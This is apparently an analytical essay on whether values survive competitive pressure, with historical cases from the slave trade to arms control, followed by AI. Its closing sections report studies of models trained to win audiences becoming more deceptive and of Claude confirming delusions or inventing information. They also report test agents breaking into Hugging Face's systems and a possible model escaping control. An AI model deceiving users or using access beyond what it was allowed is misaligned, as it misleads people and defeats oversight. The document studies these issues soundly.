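Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, argues that it is easy to survive as a state but hard to survive as a great power. Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive with very different policies. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands stopped competing to be great powers and survived, while some stronger states collapsed. If competition were as severe as some determinists suggest, weak and unambitious states should be rare.

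Rendall concludes that competition selects for influence, including the influence a state has when others imitate it. Nationalism helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe, but Germany copied it and later surpassed France. The states that become most powerful therefore tend to be those whose beliefs lead them to expand, even if expansion makes them less safe. Selection within states can counter this tendency, since voters mostly want security and tend to remove leaders who risk it. Rendall thinks this has made democracies more cautious, but that the effect is weaker in authoritarian great powers.

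Much smaller states survive too. Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, abolished its army in 1868, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000, has no army either. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that 66 of the 207 states that had existed since 1816 had disappeared, 50 of them by violence. States between two rivals were in the most danger. Violent state deaths almost ceased after 1945. She attributes much of this change to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported.

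Small states show that a value can survive among people who could never defend it, as long as stronger states leave them alone. But stronger states don't leave them alone on everything. In 2009, Liechtenstein agreed to share tax information with other governments after larger countries pressured its banks.

### What the record leaves out

Surviving societies write most history. Foragers left no account of what they thought they were losing, so historians may have missed many values that competition destroyed. Winners also tend to credit their own weapons or institutions for victories that owed a lot to disease, allies or luck.

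Dramatic losses attract more attention than quiet survival. Suppose 100 societies hold an unusual value, and stronger rivals destroy it in 20 of them while the other 80 keep it. If historians write about all 20 losses but only ten of the survivals, competition will have overridden the value in two-thirds of the cases people read about, but in only one-fifth of all cases. Nobody has a list of all the societies that held a given value, so we can't calculate the real historical share.

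### When competition was strongest

The clearest case of people losing out because they kept a value they had chosen is that of the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. They had a law against killing that they traced to an ancestor called Nunuku. In late 1835 about 900 Māori arrived from New Zealand with guns. Michael King's *Moriori* (1989) describes a council at which some younger islanders wanted to fight, but the elders persuaded them to keep the law. The newcomers killed more than 200 people and enslaved the rest. Violence, disease and slavery reduced a population of about 1,600 to 101 by 1862. Their descendants still honour the law.

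Competition overrode a value or a way of living most quickly where rivals had a large advantage that they could use at once, where they were in close contact, and where nothing sheltered the weaker side:

| Case | Rivals' advantage | Contact | Shelter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moriori from 1835 | Guns and willingness to kill | Invaders on the islands | None | Freedom lost almost at once |
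| Japan, 1639–1853 | Small at first, later large | A few trading routes | Sea and distance | Old order lasted two centuries |
| Japan, 1853–1877 | Steamships and modern guns | Warships offshore | Very little | Old order gone in 24 years |
| Scandinavian foragers | Slow growth in numbers | Farmers to the south | Rich fishing | Foraging lasted over 1,000 years |
| Britain's local power stations | Cheaper electricity | Trade | National law | Local generation declined over decades |

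Five cases are too few to do more than suggest these conditions, and anyone listing them already knows how each case ended. But the conditions do explain why Japan could keep its order for so long and then lose it so fast.

Close contact is the condition that most clearly holds for AI. Developers sell to the same customers around the world, and programs can be sent overseas in seconds. A government could block foreign AI services, but the country's exporters would still have to compete with firms that used them. No large trading country can be as isolated as Tokugawa Japan was.

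The size and speed of the advantage are less certain. The evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic suggests that one developer could gain on another quite quickly, but nobody has shown that a state holding back on AI soon becomes much weaker. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that automated labour could become the main source of economic competitiveness and that AI could let one state dominate its rivals militarily. It adds that states may race out of fear for their security, even if none wants to dominate. They could therefore race even if they overestimate the advantage.

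Some states, professions and companies are much better protected from competition than others. Nuclear weapons and the norm against conquest protect many states from anything like Perry's visit, and licensing laws can protect a country's doctors or teachers from foreign rivals. An AI developer that depends on investors has much less protection. By Milner and Solstad's reasoning, competitive pressure also depends on how evenly the leading states share power. They note that a few dominant powers can more easily cooperate to keep a technology from spreading, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons.

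Historians could learn more by adding measures of values to data like Milner and Solstad's. For each country and year, they could record legal limits on working hours, press freedom and the powers of local government. If countries dropped such protections when competition intensified and restored them when it eased, that would suggest people had kept the value and only imitated their rivals. If the protections never came back, the value may have faded, or some other cause may have removed it.

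Researchers could also run a similar test as AI spreads. They could compare law firms that compete internationally with similar firms in a protected local market, asking both in advance whether they want people to check the AI's work. If only the firms facing international competition later dropped the checks, competition would be the likely reason. If both groups dropped them equally fast, it would be more likely that the firms wanted to cut their own costs or had changed their minds. States that replace soldiers with drones would offer a harder test, because they would need fewer recruits and so lose the military reason for funding schools and respecting their citizens' votes. Researchers could then see whether those governments still spent as much on schools and respected the votes.

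## When have values held against competitive advantage?

A government that kept its schools open after drones had replaced its soldiers would be spending money on a value that no longer made it stronger. States rarely do this when the cost is high. The most expensive known exception is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, which lasted from 1807 to 1867.

### What Britain gave up

At the start of the nineteenth century, British ships carried about half of the enslaved Africans taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807. In 1833 it voted to free the slaves in most of the empire and to pay their owners £20 million, about 5% of a year's national income, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The navy meanwhile tried to stop other countries' slave ships.

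Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it about 1.8% of its national income every year for sixty years. About 5,000 Britons died, most of them from disease. For comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

The estimate is rough. Its items add up to 1.95%, which differs from the published total by the amount entered for lost exports to West Africa. More importantly, most of the total is lost business. The ships, diplomats and courts cost only 0.05% of national income a year and the compensation another 0.09%, while the lost slave trade and lost exports to the West Indies account for more than 1%. Merchants and sailors who left those trades could find other work, so the true loss was probably smaller.

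Losing even the full 1.8% of its income would have done Britain little harm as a competitor. If its economy was growing by 2% a year, the loss would have put it about eleven months behind where it would otherwise have been, and the gap would have widened only if the loss also reduced investment. The sugar planters did much worse. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in the slave economies that competed with them. By 1850 the British colonies' share of the world's sugar had fallen to 15%. Competition hurt the industry that had to act on the value, but the country could afford the loss because it had other industries.

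### Was slavery already dying?

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up much less by abolishing slavery than it seemed to. In his account, the sugar colonies had been declining since American independence, and industrialists turned against slavery to break the planters' protected hold on the sugar market. If he was right, opposition to slavery prevailed because abolition had become profitable.

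Seymour Drescher disputed this in *Econocide* (1977). He found from trade figures that the plantations were thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade. He also found that members of Parliament had paid little attention to the economics. *Rethinking the fall of the planter class* (Petley, 2012) reports that Drescher persuaded many scholars, who now tend to see abolition as a main cause of the planters' decline rather than a result of it. More recent research supports him by showing that planters were still very rich and were adopting more efficient methods.

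Williams's side still has one good point, that capitalism rose just as slavery fell. Petley quotes the historian Howard Temperley, who found it hard to believe that the two were unrelated. Industry may have helped end slavery by making Britain rich enough to do without the planters' profits and by enlarging the middle class that led the campaign. This would make abolition easier to explain, but abolition would still have been a sacrifice.

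### Why the campaign lasted

Many Britons thought slavery was wrong long before they acted against it. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the change mainly to the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who believed God would punish the whole country for the sins it tolerated. The Dissenters also saw the planters as allies of the bishops and aristocrats who kept them out of universities and public office. Opposing slavery was therefore part of their struggle to reform Britain, which may be why they were willing to pay so much to help strangers overseas.

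The campaign needed voters as well as conviction. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of the electorate, and the gap between the two main parties was usually 4% to 16% of the vote, so a government that abandoned the campaign risked losing the next election. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols and found that ideology best explained how MPs voted, according to a summary on Marginal Revolution.

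The same voters were willing to pay only so much to oppose slavery. Britain taxed foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from its own colonies, and after emancipation this cost consumers about £5 million a year. In 1846 Parliament voted to make the duties equal, which let Britons buy cheaper sugar grown by slaves in Brazil and Cuba. Planters there bought more slaves to meet the demand, while Britain was still paying for the patrols meant to stop the slave trade.

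### What naval power could do

After defeating the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar in 1805, Britain had by far the strongest navy in the world. It could give up income without much fear that a rival would use the opportunity to invade. It could also put pressure on other countries, but international law limited this by protecting merchant ships in peacetime. A slave trader could escape a British patrol by flying the flag of a country that had not agreed to searches, and many chose the American flag.

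Britain backed down when a strong country objected. It suspended its search agreement with France in 1845, and retreated from disputes with the United States in 1841 and 1858. It was harsher with weaker countries. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil banned the slave trade that year.

At the campaign's peak, more than 14% of the British fleet was looking for slave ships. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people in all, but Gwee and Tan judge that the patrols were at best modestly successful. Brazil's law did far more, since by then nearly 80% of slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, emphasises treaties and the courts that enforced them. These explanations are compatible, because Britain got some of its treaties through threats. A country without a navy like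 Britain's could have left the slave trade in 1807, but probably could not have ended it.

### Weapons that states did without

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned.

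Values were only one reason countries gave up or did without nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, which partly substituted for weapons of their own. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes. Sweden, which was neutral and had no formal security guarantee, gave up its plans in the 1960s after a long public debate. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990, when the Cold War was ending and its white minority government was preparing to share power.

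The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made restraint easier by letting inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites. A country has less reason to build a bomb if it can see that its neighbours aren't building one. But inspectors missed much of Iraq's programme before 1991, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty has done well at limiting how many countries have nuclear weapons, but the great powers that already had large arsenals have kept them.

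Countries can secretly break a weapons ban when nobody inspects, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The United States renounced them in 1969, partly because germs are hard to control in battle and it already had nuclear weapons. More than a hundred countries later joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the leak only in 1992.

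The United States had not restarted its own programme in the meantime. This may be because it didn't know how large the Soviet one was, or because it had little use for such weapons whatever its rival did. The case is therefore weak evidence that a state will keep to a ban when a rival gains a lot by cheating.

Chemical weapons are subject to better inspections. Under a convention that took effect in 1997, inspectors confirmed in 2023 that member states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria joined in 2013 but used chemical weapons again afterwards. Modern armies have masks and protective suits, so these weapons work best against civilians and poorly equipped soldiers. Most strong states therefore lost little by giving them up.

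### CFCs and the market for substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later decided to phase them out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol.

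Companies had not finished developing most of the substitutes when governments began to negotiate, which weakens the determinist objection that industry already had them. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research around 1980 because it saw no market for a more expensive chemical. In 1986 it said that it could supply substitutes in about five years if regulation created the demand. The treaty then created that demand, much as a carbon tax encourages carmakers to develop electric cars.

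The treaty also gave countries economic reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and rich members paid for much of poor members' switch away from CFCs. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, which makes large-scale cheating hard to hide. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

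### Cloning and edited embryos

After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many people expected cloned babies to follow. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that *Wired* magazine spent the next five years arguing that human cloning was the future and that people should get used to it. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned child.

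The absence of human cloning is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and scientists did not clone monkeys by the same method until about twenty years later. Few people want a clone, and, as Mechanize's founders point out, a country that cloned gifted people would have to wait decades to benefit.

Editing the genes of embryos is a closer test, because the tools are cheap and laboratories in many countries can use them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him. When a Chinese court sent him to prison in 2019, state media reported that a third edited baby had been born from the same experiment. No other scientist has announced such a birth, but investors have begun to fund companies that hope to make the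 procedure safe. Most couples who carry a genetic disease have little need for editing, because they can already avoid passing the disease on by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. The taboo will be harder to maintain if editing can one day give children advantages that testing can't.

### Nuclear power, climate and vaccines

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for cases like these more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers situations in which an actor could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, has studied three candidate cases in detail.

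Nuclear power is one example. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. In the United States, opponents mostly won stricter rules. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold rise in the cost of building American reactors to safety oversight, though other researchers also blame delays and poor management at building sites. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the countries that held back lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.

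Countries that limited nuclear power lost lives because they burned coal instead, which pollutes the air. A society can therefore uphold a value at a competitive disadvantage and still be making a mistake. The restraint also reinforced itself, because companies usually learn to build a technology more cheaply as they build more of it. When governments and protesters stopped new reactors, companies learned more slowly, and nuclear power stayed expensive enough that fewer people wanted it.

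Another of Heninger's cases is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and would cost perhaps a thousandth as much. Campaigners and many climate scientists have opposed even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown that it is safe, though showing this would require experiments. The subject was close to taboo among scientists for decades, until a prominent journal editor helped to change that in 2006. Within two years, researchers were publishing more than twenty times as many papers on it.

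The remaining case is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner. AI Impacts puts the possible gain at trillions of dollars, but its estimates of the lives at stake range from "many thousands" in one document to between 100,000 and a million in another. Researchers ran the first such trial for COVID-19 only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Ethics boards had good reason to be cautious, because people blame a board for a volunteer's death but not for the deaths of patients who waited longer for a vaccine.

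It is hard to say how strongly anyone was tempted, which AI Impacts considers the biggest weakness of its cases. The public would have gained most of the trillions, and a vaccine maker would have gained little. The firms' rivals also had to satisfy similar regulators, so no firm lost much of its market by obeying the rule. The rule would have faced a harder test if one large country had allowed challenge trials and sold its vaccines everywhere two months early.

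### The cases side by side

| Case | Advantage given up | Substitute | Who could defect | Could others see it? | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade (Britain) | Up to 1.8% of income a year | None as cheap for sugar | Any seafaring country | Often, but flags misled | 60 years, until the trade ended |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Allies' protection, for some | Dozens of states | Usually, sometimes late | Since the 1960s, with exceptions |
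| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers | Other weapons | Most states | Rarely | Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Chemical weapons | Small against modern armies | Other weapons | Most states | Usually | Since 1997, with breaches |
| CFCs | Moderate | Ready within years | Few producers at first | Yes, in the air | Since 1987, one large breach |
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Other fertility treatment | Many laboratories | Only if announced | Almost 30 years |
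| Embryo editing | Small so far | Embryo testing | Many laboratories | Only if announced | One known experiment, with births in 2018 and 2019 |
| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year | Coal, gas, later renewables | Each country for itself | Yes | Decades in Italy, never in France |
| Geoengineering | Trillions a year by mid-century | Cutting emissions | Any fairly rich state | Yes | Since 1974 |
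| Challenge trials | Up to trillions, for COVID-19 | Slower trials | Drug firms and regulators | Yes | Until 2021, for COVID-19 |

These cases were chosen because somebody had held back, so the fact that restraint lasted in most of them doesn't show how often it lasts in general. The more useful finding is that none of them involved all the leading competitors giving up something that each could have pursued in secret, that had no substitute, and that would quickly have made one of them much stronger.

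Restraint over nuclear weapons is the closest example of values holding against an enormous competitive advantage, but the strongest states already had the weapons. Britain also maintained its opposition to slavery while rivals profited from slave-grown sugar, but the advantage it gave up was commercial rather than military.

How easily cheating can be detected seems to matter a great deal where rivals would gain by it. The Soviet Union could hide germs in a laboratory more easily than a country can hide a CFC factory from instruments that sample the air. Where there is little to gain, as with cloning, restraint has lasted even though a laboratory could probably keep the work secret.

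### Did values do the work?

Maas has gathered a much longer list of about 160 candidates. In the Verfassungsblog article, he describes some of the stranger ones. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, proposed one 670,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological weapons that would have scattered "death dust". American engineers worked on nuclear-powered aircraft, and Soviet planners worked on an early version of the internet.

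The obvious criticism is that many of these were bad ideas, and dropping an idea because it doesn't work is not a case of a value holding against competition. A nuclear aircraft needs heavy shielding to protect its crew and spreads radiation if it crashes. A bomb of Teller's size would have been hard to deliver, and smaller ones could already destroy any city. Maas also lists electric cars, which he says lost ground in the early twentieth century because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine. A simpler explanation is that the batteries of the time held too little energy for long journeys. He also includes Japan's supposed firearms ban, although historians dispute that Japan gave up guns at all.

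Maas accepts that this explains some cases. He attributes others to bureaucratic rivalry or political upheaval, and finds real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few. But he argues that people tend to dismiss too many cases of restraint. Once a state has abandoned a weapon, it is easy to say that the weapon could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it, but people at the time often expected it to work. Historians also remember weapons that were built much more than those that were only planned, so some cases of restraint have probably been forgotten.

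In *No True Scotland*, Maas answers a related objection that a determinist might raise: premodern societies that did without a useful technology don't count as evidence against determinism, because they weren't properly technological. He replies that excluding them can make determinism impossible to refute. Similarly, if we define a civilisation as a society with monumental buildings and a standing army, we learn nothing from finding that all civilisations have them. Counting only the societies that led towards the Industrial Revolution doesn't help either, since historians disagree about what caused it. Maas wants to include evidence from all societies and then weigh each case.

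Maas's 160 candidate cases of restraint include societies that used a different technology, such as one that crossed the Pacific with navigational charts made of sticks. Including them seems right, but they show only that people can solve a problem in more than one way, not that they kept a value while a rival gained by dropping it. To find out how many of the candidates do show this, a researcher could look for documents, written before each decision, showing that the people responsible expected the technology to work and to give them an advantage, but rejected it for another reason. The number would probably be well below 160, but even ten good cases would refute a claim that restraint never happens.

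### Are good substitutes necessary?

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can easily restrain a technology only if it has a good, cheap substitute. Nuclear power and chemical weapons fit this claim well, but the slave trade doesn't. Parliamentary debates in the 1840s made it clear to Britons that sugar cost more to produce with free workers than with slaves, yet Britain kept up its campaign against the trade for another two decades. Human challenge trials don't fit either, because the slower trials that replaced them were a poor substitute while thousands of people were dying every day.

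If Britain's cotton mills and Sweden's good conventional army count as substitutes, as a determinist could argue, then almost anything does, and the claim no longer rules anything out. CFCs raise a different problem, since their substitutes came on to the market largely because governments had decided to restrict CFCs. A technology without a good substitute today may therefore have one in five years if somebody makes inventing one worthwhile.

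A more direct factor is how much those who hold back lose to those who don't. That loss is smaller when there is a substitute, when a rule binds every competitor, when the benefit goes mostly to the public, or when a navy keeps rivals at a distance. Barnett and his co-authors' narrower claim holds up better. They claim that people can't prevent the development of a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage, and none of the ten cases refutes this. But nuclear weapons show that most countries can still do without such a technology after a few have developed it, which would be enough to preserve many values.

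### Which conditions AI meets

Advanced AI has some of the features that made restraint possible. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and training them requires large data centres full of specialised chips. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to carry over better if this remains true. It also thinks the world would be much safer if people came to consider breaking AI rules as disgraceful as building an unlicensed reactor.

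Cheating would be harder to detect with AI, though. Anyone who visits a half-built reactor knows what it is, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same as one updating a search engine. Whether inspectors could tell them apart is a technical question. A finished model is also much easier to copy than a reactor, so the number of possible defectors could grow quickly.

Money is a bigger obstacle. Maas observes that states and firms found it easier to abandon projects that would take many years, might never pay off and earned nothing along the way. AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next one. The company that does the work gets much of the gain, unlike with geoengineering, and gets it quickly, unlike with cloning. Maas adds that past restraint often depended on one institution controlling a technology, or on strong public aversion to it, and he thinks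 both are weaker or absent for AI.

A taboo among scientists is unlikely to hold back AI now either. One held back geoengineering while very few people worked on it, but many thousands have already built careers in AI. Restricting how customers use AI may slow its development less than stopping new reactors slowed nuclear power. Anthropic's engineers already use Claude to help build later versions, so a developer could keep improving its models while selling very few of them.

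Whether general AI has good substitutes depends on what people want from it. A hospital that needs help reading X-rays can use a narrow system, but a company that wants an automated researcher has no narrow system that would do nearly as well as a general one. The Montreal Protocol created a market for new refrigerants. Governments could similarly pay for more capable narrow systems, which would make general ones easier to restrain. But rivals would still be tempted by a general system if it could invent things that narrow ones could not.

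People can also tolerate more failure in some cases than in others. The world has survived nine nuclear powers and a large secret germ weapons programme. AI Impacts warns that a single sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case a record as good as the one on nuclear weapons would not be enough. Failures to keep people in charge of decisions at work or in government are easier to tolerate, because one firm that drops its human checks does not immediately end them everywhere, though its rivals may feel they have to follow.

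Challenge trials suggest that rules of this kind could last longest where all the competitors are under the same authority. A country could require a human judge in every court or a doctor's approval for every operation without putting any court or hospital at a disadvantage to the country's others. A similar rule would be much harder to keep for its AI developers, exporters and army, because their foreign competitors wouldn't have to follow it.

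## What competition is doing to AI systems and their developers

AI developers already compete for the same customers without shared rules, so competition may be changing both the systems they build and the promises they make. The effect on the systems is easier to test, because researchers can train a model to beat a competitor and compare it with the original.

### Models trained to win an audience

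El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran this test on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for American politicians and social media posts about news stories. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of twenty people with different biographies, who commented on each pair and chose a favourite. El and Zou then trained each writing model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second form of training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the writing models to stay truthful.

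GPT-4o measured honesty by comparing each message with the original product description, biography or article. People who checked 100 examples mostly agreed with its judgments. The table shows the results of the training that used comments. A 50% win rate against the untrained version means no improvement.

| Model and task | Contests won after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
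|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nobody asked the models to lie, but in five of the six rows they misled people more often after training. In one sales pitch, a model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In one post, a model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The trained models also used more populist language in campaign statements.

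The paper's abstract makes the sales result look stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different forms of training. The 14% rise is also only about three extra misleading pitches per thousand, which is less than the difference between GPT-4o's repeated checks of the untrained model. The result for Qwen's social media posts is much more reliable. Misleading posts nearly tripled, and repeated checks gave similar results.

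Some of the results changed when El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described only by facts such as age, education and income. The trained models still won and still produced more misleading sales pitches and populist statements on average. But false claims in campaign statements didn't rise on average, and false claims in social media posts fell in three of the four training runs.

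Real people also found the trained Llama model's sales pitches more persuasive, preferring them in 520 of 925 comparisons. GPT-4o found misleading claims in only 2.6% of that model's pitches, so the preference doesn't show that lying helped, and most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. If the seller had withheld every misleading pitch and lost all those contests, the model would still have won about 53% of its contests for simulated customers. A seller who checked the pitches could therefore have stayed honest in this market and lost few contests, though a seller in a hurry might not check.

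Real customers can also return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone and leave a bad review, and American law forbids deceptive selling. Voters and readers seldom get such clear evidence that someone has misled them, so competition may damage honesty more in politics than in shops. El and Zou found that OpenAI's service refused to train GPT-4o-mini on election material, but they found no comparable restriction for sales or social media. They add that simulated customers will resemble real ones much more closely if people let AI agents shop for them.

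### Advice that people like too much

Competition for users could also weaken people's judgement, if users prefer chatbots that flatter them or decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

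Claude models rated each conversation for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, let Claude make moral judgements, or let it make personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or presented invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

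These figures measure risk rather than harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values in 0.018%. Some people immediately regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking advice may never tell the chatbot.

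The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risks. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but below average when they had acted against their own values. Risky conversations became more common over the year, even within the riskiest topics. This may be because Claude changed, because different people left ratings, or because users became more willing to confide in it.

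A company that trained its models only to please users would therefore have a reason to make this problem worse. Developers usually train with a preference model, which scores possible answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts. The share of risky answers changed little, so the scoring didn't correct the problem, though it also didn't reward it as strongly as users' ratings might have.

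This is evidence of selection pressure but not yet of value erosion, because the study doesn't show that a company loses users by protecting their judgement. Users' ratings of a response may not predict whether they will still use the product a year later. A developer could test this by giving some users, chosen at random, a version that asks what they think before it advises them. If more of them than of the other users had left for a flattering rival after six months, protecting users' judgement would be a competitive disadvantage. Otherwise, companies could protect it without losing business.

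### Promises that companies loosened

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each loosened a public commitment since the start of 2025 and mentioned competition when they did so.

In February 2025, Google removed a promise not to design or deploy AI for weapons. It had made the promise in 2018, after employees objected to a Pentagon project that used AI to help identify targets. Keeping the promise meant giving up possible revenue. In 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might have conflicted with its principles.

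Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior Google executives, defended the change by pointing to a "global competition" for leadership in AI, according to Fortune (2025). Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry* reports that Google also wanted democracies to lead. Google (2026) later said, more vaguely, that the new principles reflected its latest understanding of the opportunities and risks. Competition between countries may have persuaded Google's leaders, but a company that only wanted military contracts could have offered the same explanation.

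OpenAI kept its commitments but added an exception in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company releases a model that could, for example, greatly help someone make a biological weapon. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may now lower its own. It must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presents the exception as a response to changes among AI developers, while Fortune (2025) reports that it drew criticism.

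The reasoning behind the clause applies better to some dangers than others. If a criminal can already get weapon instructions from one unprotected model, a second source may add little risk. But if any poorly controlled model might escape human control, each company that lowers its standards adds to the danger. A promise to be more careful than the least careful rival also provides little protection if that rival is reckless.

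In the same update, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the task El and Zou trained their models to do, as a severe risk. OpenAI said this was because persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, so competition isn't the only reason companies give for narrowing their commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under European law, says the company will keep using and revising the older framework.

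Anthropic gave up more by dropping its promise to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless the company could show that the model was safe. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect without that promise on 24 February, argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost reports a second reason, that governments had come to favour competitiveness over safety.

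Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because it expected to fall behind, much as Dafoe's theory predicts that competitors will respond to a threat before it arrives. This makes it impossible to know how much it would have lost by keeping the promise. Any developer can make the same argument. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, all three will carry on, and at least two of them will be wrong.

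The new policy still requires Anthropic to publish risk reports on its models every three to six months. It also contains commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If Anthropic means this, the company still holds the value. But a voluntary policy is easy to change, and Anthropic had revised this one four more times by 8 July.

### A limit that Anthropic kept

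In the same month, Anthropic kept a different commitment. The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government told federal agencies to stop using Claude and declared the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, though it said its contract contained similar limits.

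Anthropic kept the limits after it knew what the government was threatening, which is better evidence of a value holding than most corporate promises. The refusal may also have helped it attract customers and staff who disliked the government's demand. Anthropic could lose government business without falling behind in research, whereas if it had stopped training new models, everything it sells would have been affected. The two decisions are consistent with a company that keeps a value when the competitive disadvantage is moderate and gives it up when the disadvantage looks likely to grow.

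### Pauses and withheld releases

Developers also held back some of their work in the second half of 2026, mostly after accidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

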